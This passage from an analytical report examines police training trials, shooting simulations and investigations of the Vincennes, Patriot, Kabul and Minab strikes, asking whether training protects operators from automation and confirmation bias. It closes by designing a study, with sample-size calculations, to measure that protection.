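New York's experience was the reverse. In 2018 its police department began training its 36,000 officers about implicit bias, the automatic associations that can influence people without their noticing. The John F. Finn Institute's *Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* evaluated the one-day course, concentrating on patrol officers. Groups of commands attended at randomly assigned times. Robert Worden, who led the evaluation, told the radio station WCLK (2020) that officers understood implicit bias better afterwards. But his team could not detect any effect on ethnic disparities in whom officers arrested or otherwise dealt with. Worden stressed that this does not prove the course had no effect.

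A survey at the end of the day would have made the training look successful. Lai and Lisnek (2023), in *The Impact of Implicit Bias-Oriented Diversity Training*, studied a similar day-long course with a total sample of 3,764 and found that knowledge of bias and concern about it rose immediately afterward.

### Practice, information and departmental rules

| City | Training | What chance determined | Main result |
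|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 16 hours, with simulator practice | Which officers took the course | Force down 23% for four months |
| Louisville | Two days, with staged scenarios | The order of three groups of divisions | Force down 28% |
| Indianapolis | Eight hours, without scenarios | The order of six districts, in three waves | Force down 5.0% to 19.6% |
| New York | One day on implicit bias | The order of groups of commands | No detectable change in ethnic disparities |

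The results may depend on whether a course gives officers something to do. An officer can follow the instruction "step back and wait" on the next call. A warning about unconscious bias is harder to act on, because the officer cannot tell when the bias is affecting a decision. Skitka's students did benefit from a warning about automation bias, but they had gauges to check the machine against. Practice could also explain the results, since officers in Chicago and Louisville practised decisions while those in New York mostly received information. That explanation fits Indianapolis less well, because officers there had only the classroom part of ICAT and still used less force.

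The trials also measured different things. Ethnic disparities depend partly on where commanders send patrols, which a course for patrol officers does not change. But training can still affect disparities. In Chicago, where the course barely mentioned race, arrests of Black people fell by 11% while arrests of others did not change significantly.

Another advantage in Indianapolis was that the department had already built de-escalation into its policies and other courses, and its use-of-force forms included a question about which de-escalation tactics the officer had used. Officers whose colleagues and supervisors supported the ICAT skills said they used them more often. The trial therefore shows what a short course can add in a department that already promotes de-escalation.

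Rules may reduce police use of force as much as training courses do. Engel and Cherkauskas report that departments with stricter policies on force use less of it, and that those requiring officers to record each time they draw or point a gun have fewer shootings. Departments that choose strict rules may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. It still favours conduct standards that change what officers must do over courses that try to change how they think. In *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias*, Jack Glaser similarly argues that bias training is unlikely to work, because people can hardly recognise their own implicit biases, and that limiting officers' discretion is more promising.

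### Shooting simulations

Training might also change officers' actions without removing the bias behind them. The psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues studied this with a computer task in which Black and white men appear holding a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone. Participants have a fraction of a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Untrained people mistakenly press "shoot" more often for unarmed Black men than for unarmed white men.

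*When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot* (Singh, Axt and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 study in which police officers did not make this racial error. But the officers were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was white. They seem to have associated Black men with danger, as everyone else did, but to have overridden that association before pressing the button.

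Comparing police with civilians cannot show that training caused the difference between them. A 2005 experiment, *The Consequences of Race for Police Officers' Responses to Criminal Suspects*, tested the effect of practice more directly. Officers new to a similar simulation did mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects more often, and extensive practice eliminated the bias. But race was unrelated to who was armed in that simulation, so the officers may have learned to ignore race only there and not on the street.

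Singh and colleagues, who included Correll, then asked whether the benefit of practice survives distraction. They gave some students 116 practice rounds and others only 16. During the test, all of them heard a number in each round. In the easy condition they could ignore it, and in the hardest they had to say whether it was higher or lower than the previous one. The researchers measured how much readier students were to shoot Black men than white men, where zero means no bias:

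| | Ignoring the numbers | Comparing the numbers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little practice | 0.34 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| More practice | 0.01 | 0.23 | +0.22 |

The experiment varied both training and pressure, so it could test whether training protects judgment under pressure. Practice removed the bias when students could concentrate but made no significant difference when they could not. Testing these students only in a quiet room would therefore have missed the bias that remained under pressure.

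The evidence is not strong. The rise among practised students only just reached significance (p = 0.048). The unexplained fall among the others, which could be due to chance, also helped close the gap. The practice was brief, and none of the participants were police. Practised students also remained slightly more accurate overall, making errors in about 21.5% of the hardest rounds, compared with 24.5% for the others. Singh and colleagues recommend that officers train while tired and frightened, and cite an experiment in which golfers who had practised under pressure were less likely to choke.

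### From the street to the targeting screen

The police trials are some evidence that training can change what armed professionals do under pressure. How much this evidence applies to weapons operators depends on why the courses worked.

The Chicago method seems to suit people who interpret a scene. A drone crew could use the camera view almost literally, by reporting "a man carrying something long" instead of "an armed man". An air-defence crew could ask what else a track might be. Trained officers in Chicago decided no more slowly than the others, which also helps. But an officer approving names on a ranked list has no scene to reinterpret, and ICAT's pause is useless to someone whose commander expects a decision in 20 seconds.

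Police officers deal with people face to face. They can ask a question, watch the reaction and change their minds, whereas a drone crew can usually only keep watching. Much of the Chicago course taught officers to control their irritation at disrespectful civilians, a problem that operators watching a screen rarely have.

A patrol officer also has wide discretion over whether to make an arrest. Weapons operators often act on a superior's order or a machine's recommendation, and none of these trials tested whether training helps people resist either. The trials with physicians are better evidence on machine advice.

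Police officers also tend to get more feedback on their decisions than weapons operators do. An officer who mistakes a phone for a gun usually finds out within minutes. Chicago's instructors drew on this kind of experience by starting later sessions with a discussion of how officers had applied the course on duty. Operators would have much less to discuss because they may never learn who was in a building they hit.

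Chicago's officers also had strong reasons to avoid force because they were under public scrutiny, and the course gave them a way to do so. They took it soon after the mass protests of 2020, their department was under a court-supervised reform agreement, and bystanders could film them. Weapons operators, by contrast, work largely in secret, and their commanders may want more strikes.

Police researchers can reasonably count a drop in the use of force as a success if crime and injuries do not rise. But a military targeting cell that approved 20% fewer strikes after a training course might have spared civilians or missed lawful targets, and researchers could not tell which from the total.

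## Investigations and interviews from real operations

Trials can measure the average effect of a course but reveal little about how a trained crew decides whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack. Investigators have reconstructed several such decisions, one of them minute by minute. Their findings help show whether an error began with the operator, the information available to the operator or the organisation.

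### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used.

Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, judged the training of the USS Vincennes crew satisfactory. The crew was under extreme pressure. About seven minutes passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, William Rogers, was aware of the aircraft as a possible threat for less than four of those minutes, and he spent much of that time fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns was out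 of action, and the ship had received intelligence warnings of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

The error began when an operator picked up an electronic identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved. Several of the crew then became convinced they were tracking an F-14. One petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his screen would have shown it climbing.

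| | What crew members reported or remembered | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code linked to F-14s | Only a code used by civilian aircraft, which military aircraft can also use |
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,950 feet and rising |
| Speed | About 445 knots | 385 knots |

Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancies. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit that expectation. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, because the computer had the right altitude and the crew believed each other instead. Training the crew to distrust machines would therefore not have helped. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

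One man did jump up and suggest that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The senior air-defence officer could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him within seconds, but he passed on the false report instead. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

The way the crew was organised also contributed. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left the officer's usual post to an inexperienced man who had learned the job only by doing it. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought this had removed a second check on incoming reports. He added that earlier drills had given Rogers no reason to foresee the problem. If so, the crew's training was satisfactory only by the standard of the drills, which had not overloaded the crew as the battle did. Crist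 suggested adding peak workload and stress to the Navy's simulations.

The frigate Sides tracked the same airliner. Two members of its crew recalled identifying the airliner as an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and its captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. Both crews came from the same navy, but the Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading straight for it. This is some evidence that the situation impaired the judgment of the Vincennes crew. But the ships also had different officers, who had received different reports, so this was not a controlled comparison.

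Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the senior air-defense officer. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, and the defense secretary accepted his advice to withdraw the letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, nobody faced discipline, but the Navy planned psychological testing for Aegis operators.

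Crowe was not a neutral reviewer, because he had initially told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq War trusted their system too much. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew shot it down in self-defence. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that they could check the target again before any future shot.

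The second shootdown occurred despite this precaution. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen, and an officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired immediately. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three people.

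In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) writes that the crews "did what they had been trained to do". He is a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. He says the Army had encouraged crews to trust the system without question, and had reduced their experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking.

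The crews therefore seem to have applied their training in real operations, but it had taught them the wrong lesson. More hours of the same drills might have made them act faster on a false alarm.

Unquestioning trust was especially dangerous because real targets were rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. Suppose each sortie had passed a Patriot battery once and the system had mistaken one in 1,000 for a missile. There would have been 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones, so more than 80% of the alarms would have been false. A crew that knew the system classified aircraft correctly 99.9% of the time could therefore still trust its alarms far too much.

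The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order before the second shootdown, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, since he doubts that the crew knew it had fired at an aircraft. Hawley's own explanation is less open to the charge of hindsight bias because he warned about automated air defence in a 1992 paper, but he also has an interest in showing that his warning was right.

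After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles during the invasion. This conduct standard removed the crews' opportunity for error without improving their judgment. It also put the units at risk, because a ballistic missile can arrive before the crew gets permission to fire, and they were lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

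The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet similar mistakes occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. That fits the laboratory finding that practice with one kind of machine error does not prepare people for another.

Hawley thinks crews need longer training with difficult cases, but he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. A general described their work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training can improve what crews do in that minute, but Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to stay vigilant for the rest of the day.

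*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame for both the Vincennes and Patriot accidents on how the military acquires and develops software. Its example is an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a fix but did not prioritize it because they doubted crews would leave the computer on for so long. Better training might have led crews to restart the machine more often, but the developers could have made those restarts unnecessary by prioritizing the fix.

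### Two services, two ways of using similar machines

CSET compared how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. The systems can do much the same things, but the services gave their operators different roles:

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Can it fire without a human action? | Yes, and a person can halt the engagement | Yes, and a person can halt the engagement |
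| Normal practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify an aircraft |
| Emphasis in training | Quick reactions and trust in the system | Human responsibility, with warnings that equipment may fail |
| Error in the best-known accident | Crews accepted false classifications | The crew disregarded correct altitude data |

In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so operators had to confirm the engagements, and they did so on misidentified tracks. The requirement for human confirmation therefore mattered less than what the Army had led operators to expect from the machine.

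CSET's comparison is good evidence that an organisation can shape automation bias, but it does not establish which approach is safer. The Army and Navy accidents happened 15 years apart and in very different conditions. The Navy manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991, so it is not evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. Under that manual, sailors are also meant to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not return the correct identification signal, which pushes the person in charge towards firing.

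CSET also credits Aegis with identifying Flight 655 as civilian, but Crowe noted in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgment. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing but did not label it as an airliner. A better display could still have helped, because the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended adding an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

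### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota because the military believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

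The people running the strike feared a second bombing, but they had followed the car for about eight hours and had more time to observe than the Vincennes crew did. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He attributed it to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Those running the strike had interpreted Ahmadi's ordinary errands as preparations for an attack.

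In Kabul, long observation by drone gave people more material for a mistaken interpretation, although it is supposed to make crews' judgment better than that of a pilot who passes over once. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child.

Said's recommendations dealt mainly with how the team worked. He wanted better sharing of information, procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. One way to counter the bias is to assign someone to argue against the prevailing interpretation. The camera-view exercise from the Chicago police course might also help.

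The Pentagon punished nobody for the strike. It built up its civilian-protection work afterwards but dismantled much of it before the war with Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

### The school in Minab, 2026

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. There is no final death toll. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News, gives Iranian state media's figure of 168. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a count by the investigative outlet Drop Site News of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times, puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

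The Pentagon's investigation was all but complete by September, but officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about it therefore comes from unnamed officials, and some claims have much better support than others:

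| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Preliminary military inquiry and a UN fact-finding mission | Well supported, though Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting data were out of date | People briefed on the inquiry, and satellite images | Well supported |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry | Reported, but the full findings are unpublished |
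| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | The same officials | Reported, but a review might not have caught the error |
| Senior officials ignored repeated warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | Alleged |
| The strike was reckless and a war crime | The UN mission, on "reasonable grounds" | A finding by investigators, not a court's verdict; the Pentagon declined to comment on it |

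The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The law and policy website Just Security reports that fences, bright paint and playgrounds set the school apart from the base between 2013 and 2016, while the Defense Intelligence Agency continued to label it a military target. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command officers used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates.

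The Los Angeles Times reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Whatever training the analyst had was enough to detect the changes, but the organisation failed to pass the observation on. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's more serious allegation that officials ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence.

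It is less clear why planners chose the building for the first day of strikes. Early sources told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was on the target list as a factory, or that the military might have mistaken it for an arms depot. The UN mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the site still had its old classification as a Guard facility. These accounts may partly overlap, but they suggest different failures of verification.

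Maven's role is also disputed. Former officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans and stale data, not AI. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Both accounts can be right, since people supplied the wrong label and others may have checked less carefully because they thought the software would catch it. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

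Nobody has explained publicly why staff expected this of Maven. They may have been poorly taught about its limits, or taught well but forgot in the rush. The planners were under pressure to prepare an opening attack in which American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took several minutes in Maven. A course could have corrected a false belief about the software, but it would not have given the planners more time to work on the lists.

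Civilian-harm specialists might have mapped the surroundings and assessed who was there. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Staff cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning contributed to the lack of one. The military failed to keep a safeguard around the operators, and this failure does not show how well they would have judged an up-to-date file.

Palantir has since added a function that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies or reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had caught some anomalies. The function is a sensible remedy for stale data, but it could also strengthen the belief that the software will catch everything.

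### Why accident reports contain only trained crews

None of these investigations can measure how much training protects judgment, because no untrained crew faced the same situation. Suppose trained crews make ten fatal mistakes in 1,000 difficult engagements. Training prevented 90% of the mistakes if untrained crews would have made 100, and none if they would also have made ten. Investigators would have the same ten mistakes to study in either case. The Vincennes disaster shows that satisfactory training was not enough to prevent a terrible error, but not that an untrained crew would have done as well.

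Successes also leave much less evidence, because when an operator doubts a target, checks it and holds fire, there is usually no wreckage or public inquiry. The correct judgment aboard the Sides is on record only because another ship shot the airliner down.

Investigators also know the outcome. They can pick out the one remark about a commercial aircraft, which Rogers heard in a noisy control room among reports of gunboats and an F-14. This can make the right answer seem more obvious than it was. Armed forces that investigate themselves may instead excuse too much, or blame a junior officer for following a bad procedure.

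In all four cases, the public evidence suggests mainly that people misidentified what they were attacking, rather than recognising civilians and firing anyway. This is a reason to give operators better information and more practice in questioning it. But these investigations concern apparent mistakes, so they do not show that willingness to attack civilians is rarely the problem in war. Deliberate crimes are more likely to appear in criminal files or stay hidden.

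### Distance and closeness in drone crews

Drone crews may watch a man for days, see him with his family, and keep the camera on the scene after the strike to assess the damage. The common image of crews killing coldly from a safe distance is therefore at best incomplete.

Brandon Bryant, a former American drone sensor operator, told *Der Spiegel* in 2012 that he saw a child run round the corner of a building just before a missile struck. When the crew asked whether they had killed a child, someone watching elsewhere replied that it was a dog. Bryant did not believe it. This is one man's recollection, but in his account distance did not hide the victim or spare the operator. The reply also gave the crew a way to avoid the moral question, which is how moral disengagement works.

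Psychologists use the term moral injury for lasting distress after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deeply held moral beliefs. It differs from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which is often linked to fear for one's life. A drone operator in Nevada has little reason to fear death but may still feel guilt or betrayal.

Most available figures measure general distress or PTSD, not moral injury. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014), Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. They compared this with rates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment.

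*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in United States Air Force "Drone" Operators* (2014), a related survey of 1,094 aircrew, found 10.7% in the high-distress range and 1.6% in the high range for PTSD symptoms. Such figures depend heavily on how researchers define a case, as the difference between 4.3% and 1.6% illustrates. The crews named staff shortages, extra duties, shift work and long hours as their worst sources of stress, so much of their distress may have had little to do with killing. About half of those invited responded, and aircrew may hide symptoms that could keep them from flying.

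Jean Otto and Bryant Webber's *Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft in the United States Air Force* (2013) used medical records to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had 25.0 diagnoses or counselling cases per 1,000 person-years, against 15.9 for the others. After adjustment for age, deployments, length of service and earlier problems, the rate ratio was 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.5. The adjusted rates were therefore broadly similar, although the drone pilots did not fly into danger.

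These numbers are good evidence that distance does not make operators immune to emotional harm. They are weak evidence about moral judgment, because an operator can suffer badly after a careless decision or feel nothing after a careful and lawful one. None of these studies compared crews with different ethics training, so they cannot show whether training reduces moral injury.

Watching people closely does not guarantee that operators will care about them either. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for several hours, looking for a reason to attack. Image analysts reported possible children, but the crew cast doubt on those reports, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to call out children than rifles. American helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which were carrying civilians. Local elders put the dead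 at 23. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated, blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, among other failures.

Moral closeness therefore depends on what a crew expects to see and how it understands its task, as well as on the quality of the picture. An officer who approves names on a machine-ranked list may never get the long, intimate view that troubles drone crews, so the studies of those crews are a poor guide to that officer's feelings.

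Alexander argued in 2025 that operators may also feel responsible for a machine's acts, the opposite of what the theory of the moral buffer predicts. Both reactions are possible, even in the same person, who might feel little when approving a target and a great deal on learning who died. Operators can feel responsible even when they had little control. For example, an officer with 20 seconds per target could feel deep guilt over a strike they had no realistic chance of judging properly. Training that stresses personal responsibility could then add to the officer's distress without preventing the next wrong strike, unless the officer also had the time and authority to stop it.

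## A study that would measure the protection

Accident investigators cannot see how an untrained crew would have handled the same aircraft or the same white Toyota. Researchers can make that comparison by giving trained and untrained people the same decisions, with and without pressure. They need four error rates, one for each group in each condition, and few studies of armed professionals have measured all four.

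### The formula and an invented example

Let U be the error rate of untrained operators and T the error rate of trained ones. Let 0 stand for decisions made without the pressure and 1 for decisions made under it. The protective effect, P, is the share of the pressure's harm that training removes:

P = 1 − (T1 − T0) / (U1 − U0)

If P is 0, pressure adds as many errors among trained operators as among untrained ones. If P is 1, it adds none among trained operators. A negative P means training made operators more vulnerable to the pressure.

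Suppose that an error means approving a target the machine has wrongly recommended, and that the pressure is a 20-second deadline. These figures are invented:

| | Without the deadline | With the deadline | Added by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% (U0) | 40% (U1) | 30 points |
| Trained | 5% (T0) | 26% (T1) | 21 points |
| Advantage of training | 5 points | 14 points | 9 points |

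P is 1 − 21/30, or 0.30, so training removed 30% of the harm from the deadline. If the deadline had raised trained operators' error rate by as many points as it raised the others', their rate would have gone from 5% to 35%. It rose to 26%, so the protection was 9 points. Under the deadline, trained operators' error rate was 14 points lower than the others'. The other 5 points of that difference are general improvement, which was also present without a deadline.

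### How many people the study needs

Suppose each person makes one decision, and the researchers use a two-sided test at the 5% level and want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of the expected size (80% power). *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard sample-size formula for comparing two error rates. The researchers multiply each group's error rate by one minus that rate, add the results, multiply the sum by 7.85, which is (1.96 + 0.842)², and divide by the square of the difference they hope to detect. The protective effect depends on four error rates, so its formula adds four terms instead of two.

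| Effect to detect | Calculation | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline harms untrained operators (30 points) | 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.30² | 29 | 2 | 58 |
| Trained operators do better under the deadline (14 points) | 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1924) / 0.14² | 173 | 2 | 346 |
| Training reduces the deadline's harm (9 points) | 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.24 + 0.0475 + 0.1924) / 0.09² | 552 | 4 | 2,208 |

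Detecting the protection takes more than six times as many people as detecting the advantage under pressure. Researchers often underestimate this difference. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a study with 80% power to detect an effect has only 51% power to show that another factor eliminates it, if the groups stay the same size. Showing that the factor only shrinks the effect requires even larger groups.

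If the researchers put 173 people in each of the four groups, they would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the 9 points. A positive result would also overstate the effect, because with groups that small only an estimate above 11 points would be statistically significant. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which the significant results overstate the true effect more than threefold.

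Even 552 people per group would give only a rough estimate of the size of the protection. The 95% confidence interval around 9 points would run from about 3 to 15, which corresponds to a P between roughly 0.1 and 0.5. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many people.

The example may also be optimistic. Naqvi and colleagues report that differences between two active courses are often only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the example's 14 points are about 0.3. Pressure might also do less harm than the example assumes. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8% but only slightly increased errors in deciding whether to shoot. If the deadline raised the untrained group's error rate from 10% to 20% and the trained group's from 5% to 12%, P would still be 0.30, but detecting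 it would take about 3,500 people per group.

Researchers can recruit fewer people by having each person make several decisions. One person's decisions resemble each other, so 20 decisions from one officer provide less information than one decision from each of 20 officers. If the correlation between an officer's decisions is 0.2, showing each officer 20 planted errors would reduce the number of people needed per group from 552 to about 133. But for the machine to seem 95% accurate, those 20 errors must be spread among 400 recommendations. At 72 seconds each, the recommendations would fill an eight-hour shift, and officers without a deadline would need longer.

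### Testing whole crews

Members of a crew influence one another and often share an instructor, so their errors are not independent. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people in a crew and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike crewmates are than people from different crews. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a range of 0 to 0.20 for most such correlations in education.

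With crews of four and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 1.3, and the study needs about 718 people per group instead of 552. With a correlation of 0.20, it needs about 883. These figures assume that each crew member makes a separate decision. If the crew makes one decision together, each crew counts as one observation, and the study would need 552 crews per group, or more than 8,800 people altogether.

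Few forces could spare so many crews. A more realistic design would have each crew make many decisions, some under the pressure and some without it. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* lists adjustments for such crossover designs and for trials in which groups take a course at different times.

### How P can mislead

A high P can reflect bad judgment. If trained operators approved 40% of the wrong targets in both conditions, P would be 1. Similarly, orders made little difference to the new cadets in Caspar and colleagues' experiment because the cadets' sense of agency already seemed weak. Researchers should therefore always publish the four error rates along with P.

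P is also unstable when the pressure does little harm to untrained people, because the formula divides by that harm. If the deadline added only 2 points to untrained people's errors, a chance difference of 1 point among trained people would move P by 0.5. A small trial with untrained people can show beforehand whether the pressure is strong enough.

P also counts errors in percentage points, and comparing proportions can give a different answer, as with the brigade in Iraq. In the example, the deadline multiplies untrained errors by 4 and trained errors by 5.2. Training therefore reduces the number of errors that pressure adds but makes the proportional increase larger. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) describes the same problem in trials that combine two treatments.

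Percentage points are the better measure of harm because the number of wrong strikes the pressure causes is what matters to civilians. They are less reliable as evidence about psychology. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that an interaction smaller than both main effects may only reflect the scale of measurement, and the invented example has such an interaction.

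Researchers can largely avoid the problem by teaching everyone to recognise targets equally well when there is no deadline. Suppose both groups then had a 10% error rate without a deadline, but with one the untrained group's rate rose to 40% and the trained group's to 26%. The trained group's rate would have risen less in both percentage points and proportion, and P would be 0.47. Detecting the difference would also take only about 245 people per group, because protection would account for the whole 14-point gap.

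### The design

A study with police officers came close to this design. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, describes how Oudejans tested 17 officers' shooting against cardboard targets and against an opponent who sometimes fired back with painful soap cartridges. The officers were in two groups, and before training both groups shot worse at the opponent. One group then practised for three hours against opponents and the other against cardboard. Afterwards, facing the opponent no longer reduced the first group's accuracy but still reduced the second group's. A high P would produce this pattern, but the study was very small, and the officers had to hit a target rather than decide whether to shoot.

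A study of weapons operators should first assign them at random to one of two courses. Half would take the judgment course, which would explain automation bias and have them practise with a faulty machine under a deadline. The rest would take a comparison course on a subject such as equipment faults, with the same length, instructors and amount of simulator time. Otherwise the judgment group might do better because of extra attention or familiarity with the simulator. Both courses would include the same lessons in recognising targets.

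The study should vary accountability separately from the courses, because armed forces tend to introduce courses and stricter supervision together. The ethics course in Iraq mixed the two by having soldiers' own leaders teach it. Half of the people in each course would know that a reviewer will examine what evidence they opened and whether they decided correctly, and the other half would have only the usual supervision. The study should include accountability because, in Shah and Bliss's experiment, it removed the extra errors caused by a less reliable machine. Researchers should also ask people afterwards how accountable they felt, since *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* links that feeling to fewer errors among students as well as pilots.

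Researchers can also test accountability reviews without increasing the total of 2,208 people, because everyone can contribute to the estimates for both the course and the reviews. This works only if the course and the reviews do not change each other's effects. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* advises researchers to state that assumption. Testing whether the course protects people 9 points more when they also expect a review would take about 8,800 people, so researchers should not promise an answer in most studies.

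Each study should vary one main pressure, or researchers will not know which one the training countered. An officer approving targets could have 20 seconds or 10 minutes to decide on each one. An air-defence crew could face a quiet screen, or several approaching tracks and an insistent commander. Fatigue would need its own study that tests the same people when rested and after a run of night shifts.

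The machine's planted errors should include both wrong recommendations and missed targets, because practice with one did not help people with the other. Some errors should be of a kind the course never covered. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls an exercise with planted errors a reliance drill and suggests varying how serious the errors are, since missing an obvious mistake is stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one.

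Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following a machine on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. To detect it, researchers should also have every participant judge some targets without the machine. In Hunter and colleagues' proposed trial, which includes unaided judgments, about 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would show whether drills reduce over-reliance, but not whether they protect judgment from haste, because every student would have the same time limit.

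### Counting wrongful refusals

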